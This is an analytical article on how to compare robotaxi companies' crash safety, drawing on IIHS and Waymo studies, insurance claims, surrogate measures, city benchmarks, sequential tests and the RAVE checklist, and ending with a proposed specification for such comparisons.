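IIHS ranks car models by driver deaths, so it has no general objection to rankings. In its study of self-driving cars, however, it gave a rate only for Waymo and did not estimate the other companies' missing mileage. IIHS's comment to NHTSA, signed by the study's first author, Teoh, describes the study as a comparison of Level 4 cars with human drivers.

Even the result for Waymo applies only to the cities, roads and years in the study. Washington (2026), in *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments*, called it promising but narrow. He reported that NAMIC, an insurers' trade association, wants credible data on the frequency, severity, causes and repair costs of crashes before its members price automated miles differently from human-driven ones. Insurers have a practical reason to wait, because they would lose money if they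 set premiums from a misleading rate.

Declining to rank companies can benefit those that disclose less. Waymo publishes its driverless mileage, so researchers can calculate its crash rates and reporters can single out its weakest city, as they did with Austin. A company that withholds its mileage avoids that scrutiny, and researchers who decline to guess can't say whether its cars are safer or more dangerous than Waymo's. As long as reporting mileage is voluntary, a company with a poor crash rate has a good reason to withhold its mileage.

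## What would allow a sound comparison sooner?

If every company published its driverless mileage, as Waymo does, researchers could detect a twofold difference in injury crash rates between two fleets after about 37 million miles each. Insurance claims, near misses and simulations can provide evidence earlier, but they can't yet replace injury counts because their link to injuries may differ between companies.

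### How Waymo's results became clear

Waymo's first large study, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Data to Human Benchmarks* (2023), covered 7.14 million driverless miles through October 2023. Over that distance, Waymo's cars had 15 police-reported crashes, compared with about 35 expected for human drivers, and three injury crashes, compared with about 20. Both differences were statistically significant. The revised version, Kusano (2023), gives a higher injury rate, which implies a fourth injury crash. That one crash lowered the estimated reduction in injury crashes from 85% to 80%.

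The same study shows that a record with no injury crashes means little at low mileage. Waymo had driven only about 47,000 miles in Los Angeles, with no injury crashes, and the confidence interval for its injury crash rate there ran from zero to 33 times the human rate.

The next table adds later results. The figures for 21.2 million miles come from Understanding AI's *Human drivers are to blame for most serious Waymo collisions*, and those for 71.1 and 271.3 million come from Waymo. The first interval is the published one, and the others are exact intervals that treat the human rate as known.

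| Driverless miles | Crash outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected at the human rate | Rate ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.14 million | Police-reported | 15 | 35 | 0.43 | 0.22 to 0.76 |
| 7.14 million | Any injury (revised) | 4 | 20 | 0.20 | 0.05 to 0.51 |
| 21.2 million | Airbag | 5 | 31 | 0.16 | 0.05 to 0.38 |
| 71.1 million | Airbag | 34 | 117 | 0.29 | 0.20 to 0.41 |
| 271.3 million | Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 0.18 | 0.15 to 0.21 |
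| 271.3 million | Airbag | 79 | 436 | 0.18 | 0.14 to 0.23 |
| 271.3 million | Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 0.05 | 0.01 to 0.15 |

Serious-injury crashes took the longest to compare. At Waymo's current benchmark of 0.21 per million miles, human drivers would have had only 1.5 such crashes over the first 7.14 million miles, so even a Waymo count of zero would not have been statistically significant. Over 56.7 million miles, human drivers would have had about 12, and a Waymo count of five or fewer would have been significant.

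In a study covering 56.7 million miles, Waymo's researchers divided crashes into 11 types. According to Jang, the largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections, and injuries in single-vehicle crashes were also significantly lower.

In the 2026 data, Waymo had clearly fewer injury crashes than expected with pedestrians (7 against 93) and cyclists (9 against 65). The exact intervals for the rate ratios are 0.03 to 0.16 for pedestrians and 0.06 to 0.26 for cyclists. The IIHS study had too few of these crashes to establish a difference for either group. Waymo's advantage is smallest in front-to-rear collisions, where it had 88 injury crashes against 169 expected.

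Some cities still have very small counts. Waymo reported in June 2026 that it had no crashes with serious or fatal injuries in Atlanta, and that human drivers would have had about 1.2 over the same mileage. Its newest release covers 8.6 million miles there and lists a 100% reduction. Human drivers would average 1.9 such crashes over that distance, so a fleet only as safe as human drivers would have a 15% chance of having none.

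Waymo does not yet report fatal crashes separately because it considers its mileage too low for a statistically significant result. At the human rate in the IIHS study, about six fatal crashes would be expected over 271.3 million miles, so a count of zero or one would be significantly lower. If Waymo's true rate were 80% below the human rate, it would have about a 66% chance of a count that low, which is less than the 80% statistical power studies usually aim for. Waymo says it publishes its benchmarks and planned analyses before testing an outcome, and waits until its power calculations suggest that the mileage could be enough. This makes it harder to pick a moment when the record happens to look good.

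The airbag figures also show why a comparison should cover the same months for each company. Waymo averaged 0.48 airbag crashes per million miles over its first 71.1 million miles and 0.22 over the next 200.2 million. Chance alone would produce a drop that large less than 1% of the time, though new cities and changes in Waymo's methods may explain part of it. Pooling each company's whole history could compare one company's early software with another's recent software.

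Waymo employees wrote these studies, but outsiders can check much of the work. Waymo's downloadable data list its miles by city and the federal report number of every crash it counted. The IIHS researchers made their own judgments about which crashes to include and found a 68% reduction, which supports the direction and rough size of Waymo's results. Their finding doesn't verify the mileage, which still comes from Waymo.

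### Insurance claims

The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared liability claims instead of crash reports. Over the first 3.8 million miles, Waymo had 76% fewer property damage claims than human drivers and no bodily injury claims. A follow-up study covered 25.3 million miles. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarizes its results as 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims.

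Swiss Re also compared Waymo with human drivers in newer cars, from model years 2018 to 2021, and found reductions of 86% and 90%. All four reductions were statistically significant, so newer safety equipment explains only a small part of the gap.

Insurance claims have some advantages over company crash reports. The person filing a claim has a financial reason to report the crash, and the company can't choose how to describe the crash. Property damage claims are also more common than serious injuries, so they accumulate faster.

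However, these were third-party claims, which people make against a driver they hold responsible. If a human driver rear-ends a robotaxi, the claim usually goes to the human's insurer. A fleet that brakes too abruptly could therefore be in many crashes but face few claims. People may also be quicker to claim against a large company than against another driver, and injury claims can arrive long after a crash. Comparing two robotaxi companies would require claims from both over known mileage, and the companies would need similar practices for settling minor damage privately.

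### Minor crashes, hard braking and near misses

Frequent events can reveal a difference in fewer miles. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) reported that 6.1 million miles with trained operators were enough to detect moderate-to-large differences in event rates in the two lowest severity classes. Waymo used those rates to track its own progress.

The San Francisco results from the 7.14 million mile study show why it is risky to substitute such events for injuries. Waymo's rate for crashes of any severity was 0.92 times the human rate, with an interval of 0.58 to 1.39, which suggests little or no difference. Its injury rate was 0.10 times the human rate. That figure came from one crash, but the upper end of its interval was still only 0.66.

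The minor-crash result also depended heavily on definitions. Leaving out contacts that changed both vehicles' speeds by less than 1 mph lowered the ratio from 0.92 to 0.45. Using a benchmark from ride-hail drivers' recorded trips lowered it to 0.29. The main comparison included 29 crashes, far more than the single injury crash, but the larger count didn't make the result more dependable.

*RAVE Checklist* (Scanlon, Teoh and colleagues, 2024), a set of guidelines for such studies, warns that minor and severe crashes can have different causes, so a reduction in one doesn't imply an equal reduction in the other. Waymo's results support the warning, since its injury crashes fell by 48% in front-to-rear collisions and by 96% at intersections. A measure that mostly reflects one of those types would give a wrong estimate for the other.

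Hard braking and near misses are a further step away from injuries. Suppose two fleets have a and b hard-braking events over equal distances, and an analyst uses them to estimate the ratio of the fleets' injury rates. The estimate has an extra source of error, because one company's hard-braking events may lead to injuries more often than the other's:

Variance of ln(estimated injury ratio) ≈ 1/a + 1/b + s²

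Here s is the uncertainty in that difference. If s is 0.4 and each fleet has 5,000 hard-braking events, the counts contribute 0.0004 to the variance and the uncertain link contributes 0.16. The estimate is then about as precise as one from 12 or 13 injury crashes per fleet, and recording more hard-braking events would not noticeably improve it. An estimate that precise could still be useful for two young fleets, but measuring s would first require injury data from several companies.

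Common definitions would help. TRL's *Minimum Dataset Specification*, a British proposal for monitoring automated vehicles in use, covers both lagging measures, which count harm after it happens, and leading measures, which give earlier signs of risk. It recommends thresholds for triggering a recording and the data to keep, but calls for wider review before anyone settles them. Without common thresholds, a company could have fewer "hard-braking events" just because its software records only sharper stops.

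Another approach uses the speed of each crash to estimate the chance of an injury. Suppose a fleet has 20 crashes: 12 with a 1% chance of injury, 6 with a 5% chance and 2 with a 30% chance. The expected number of injury crashes is 0.12 + 0.30 + 0.60, or about 1.0, even if nobody was hurt. This makes the comparison depend less on luck in who gets injured. But Scanlon and colleagues caution that the risk estimates may rest on hidden assumptions about seat belts, seating positions and vehicle design, and can overstate the risk at low speeds.

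Simulation could allow a comparison without waiting for companies to drive more miles. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and tested its software in each driver's place. In simulation, the software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the driver who had to respond. An independent laboratory could compare companies by running each one's software through the same simulated crashes. The results would depend on how accurately the simulation reproduced sensors and road users, and would not cover failures that human drivers never cause.

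### Adjusting for different cities

A matched benchmark estimates how many crashes human drivers would have on the same kinds of roads and in the same places as a company's fleet. Waymo excludes freeways and weights human crash rates by where its cars drive. For example, if a fleet drives half its miles in a district with 6 human crashes per million miles and half in one with 2, its benchmark is 4 crashes per million miles, regardless of where most people in the city drive.

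The numerator and denominator must also match. National police reports for 2022 give 1.9 crashes per million miles but 3.3 *crashed vehicles* per million, because most crashes involve more than one vehicle. A robotaxi company counts its own vehicles' crashes, so 3.3 is the right figure for comparison. Electrek compared Tesla with a human rate of 2 per million, which is close to 1.9. Using 3.3 would reduce the gap it reported from ninefold to about five and a half times.

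Benchmarks could in principle link companies that work in different cities. Suppose Fleet A has 10 injury crashes in 10 million miles in San Francisco, and Fleet B has 6 in 10 million miles in Phoenix. Waymo's human benchmarks for those cities are 6.71 and 1.95 injury crashes per million miles:

Fleet A: 10 crashes ÷ 67.1 expected = 0.15

Fleet B: 6 crashes ÷ 19.5 expected = 0.31

Fleet B's crash rate is 40% lower than Fleet A's before adjustment but about twice as high after it. The exact interval for the adjusted ratio runs from 0.6 to 6.3, which includes 1, so the adjusted rates don't show which fleet is safer.

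The adjustment also assumes that a city three times as dangerous for human drivers is three times as dangerous for robotaxis. Waymo's data contradict this. Its injury rate is 0.67 per million miles in San Francisco and 0.56 in Phoenix, a much smaller gap than the one between the human rates. If these two Waymo fleets were separate companies, the adjustment would make the Phoenix one look 2.9 times as dangerous as the San Francisco one, with an approximate interval of 2.0 to 4.2.

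Comparing companies within a city they share is much more reliable than comparing each with human drivers and then comparing the results. If the companies share several cities, an analyst can calculate the ratio of their crash rates in each city and combine the ratios, giving more weight to cities with more crashes. Matching by crash type can then help explain a difference, but it divides the crashes into smaller groups and can't make a small total more informative.

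Comparing only the mix of crash types doesn't require mileage data, and Jang's study makes this comparison for every company that files reports. But a fleet that halved every type of crash would have the same mix as before, so the method can't show which fleet crashes less.

### Tests that allow monthly checking

Sequential tests let an analyst recheck a comparison after every monthly data release, because they keep the overall chance of a false alarm below a chosen limit no matter how many times the analyst checks. They grew out of work by the statistician Abraham Wald in the 1940s.

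Suppose Fleets A and B drive equal distances, and the analyst wants to know whether B crashes more often. If their true rates are equal, half of all crashes should be B's. If B's rate is double, two-thirds should be. The analyst starts with a score of 1 and updates it after each crash:

Fleet B crashes: multiply the score by (2/3) ÷ (1/2) = 4/3

Fleet A crashes: multiply the score by (1/3) ÷ (1/2) = 2/3

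When the rates are equal, the two multipliers are equally likely and average 1, so the expected score stays at 1, even if the analyst stops as soon as the score reaches 20. Since the score is never negative, the chance that it ever reaches 20 is then at most 1 in 20. An analyst can therefore check after every crash and still keep the risk of a false alarm at or below that level.

The extra freedom makes the test somewhat less sensitive. If Fleet A has had 10 crashes, Fleet B needs 25 crashes to bring the score to 20, whereas a single one-sided test on a date fixed in advance would need only 20 crashes from Fleet B. If B's crash rate is double A's, the score takes about 55 crashes on average to reach 20, but an unlucky sequence can take far longer.

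Real fleets drive unequal distances, which change over time. If Fleet B drives a share m of the two fleets' miles in a given month, the multipliers become 2/(1 + m) for a Fleet B crash and 1/(1 + m) for a Fleet A crash. If Fleet B drives a tenth of the miles, they are 1.82 and 0.91. The analyst needs both companies' monthly mileage to calculate the multipliers, and should wait for late crash reports before updating the score.

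Testing in both directions raises the threshold from 20 to 40. Testing all ten pairs among five companies in both directions raises it to 400. The test also can't correct for differences in how companies report crashes.

### The RAVE checklist

The RAVE (Retrospective Automated Vehicle Evaluation) checklist came out of a working group that met in Washington in January 2024. Its authors include researchers from Waymo, Cruise, IIHS, Swiss Re and several universities. It has 15 recommendations, and Waymo says work is under way to turn it into an international standard. The most relevant ones for comparing companies are to:

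- match the crash definitions, driving conditions and units on both sides
- prefer outcomes that anyone can measure directly, such as airbag deployments
- report the uncertainty and test how much the result depends on the analyst's choices
- state where the cars drove and whether a human operator was present
- avoid drawing conclusions about severe crashes from minor ones
- give crashes per mile instead of miles per crash.

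Miles per crash can mislead because equal increases in it don't mean equal reductions in the crash rate. Going from 250,000 to 500,000 miles per crash reduces the crash rate by 50%, while going from 750,000 to 1 million, also an increase of 250,000, reduces it by only 25%.

The checklist was written for comparisons with human drivers, and one of its main rules doesn't carry over well to comparisons between two companies. It advises researchers to make choices that understate the automated system's safety when the evidence is unclear, but an assumption that understates one company's safety favors the other. The analyst should instead publish the result under each reasonable assumption and draw a conclusion only if the order stays the same. The checklist also recommends but does not require adjusting for differences in driving conditions, and it sets no minimum number of crashes. A company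 comparison needs stricter rules on both.

### A specification for comparing companies

A sound comparison would need five things, most of which are cheap.

| Requirement | What exists today | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| One crash definition for all companies | NHTSA's form records injuries and airbag deployments | Checking reports against police records |
| Driverless miles by month and city | Waymo publishes totals by city, and California collects mileage | About 1,600 hours of reporting a year |
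| A severity level fixed in advance | Waymo publishes its benchmarks before it tests them | No switching to a more striking outcome later |
| A confidence interval for each rate ratio | Exact formulas and free software | Almost nothing |
| At least 25 expected crashes in each fleet | Waymo meets this for injuries and airbags | Waiting for more miles |

The definition should cover only driverless cars in traffic on surface streets, with freeway driving counted separately. Airbag deployments are a cleaner outcome than injuries, because Waymo's airbags open whether or not anyone is in the car. Empty cars affect injury counts more, since they have no occupants to injure. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reported that Waymo's cars have no passenger for nearly half of their miles in California. The monthly figures should therefore separate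 occupied miles from empty ones.

The minimum should be based on expected crashes, calculated from each fleet's miles and one common rate. A minimum based on actual crashes would let a dangerous fleet into the comparison sooner than a safe one with the same mileage. If a small fleet has 25 expected crashes and its true rate is half that of a very large fleet, the comparison has about an 80% chance of showing a significant difference. The chance is higher if the small fleet's rate is double.

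The wait for a sound comparison depends mostly on how severe the crashes being compared are. The next table uses Waymo's crash rates and assumes that a fleet drives 550,000 miles a week, roughly the pace estimated for Tesla in October 2026.

| Outcome | Waymo's crashes per million miles | Miles for 25 expected crashes | Time at 550,000 miles a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police-reportable | 1.28 | 20 million | 8 months |
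| Any injury | 0.67 | 37 million | 16 months |
| Airbag deployment | 0.29 | 86 million | 3 years |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 2.3 billion | 79 years |

Any-injury crashes are the best choice for a first comparison. Police-reportable crashes would give a result in half the time, but someone would have to judge each one from narratives of uneven quality. Airbag deployments could serve as a check. A growing fleet would reach both thresholds sooner than the table suggests.

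The minimum should apply only to claims about which company is safer. A sequential test can raise a warning about a much more dangerous fleet long before the fleet has 25 expected crashes.
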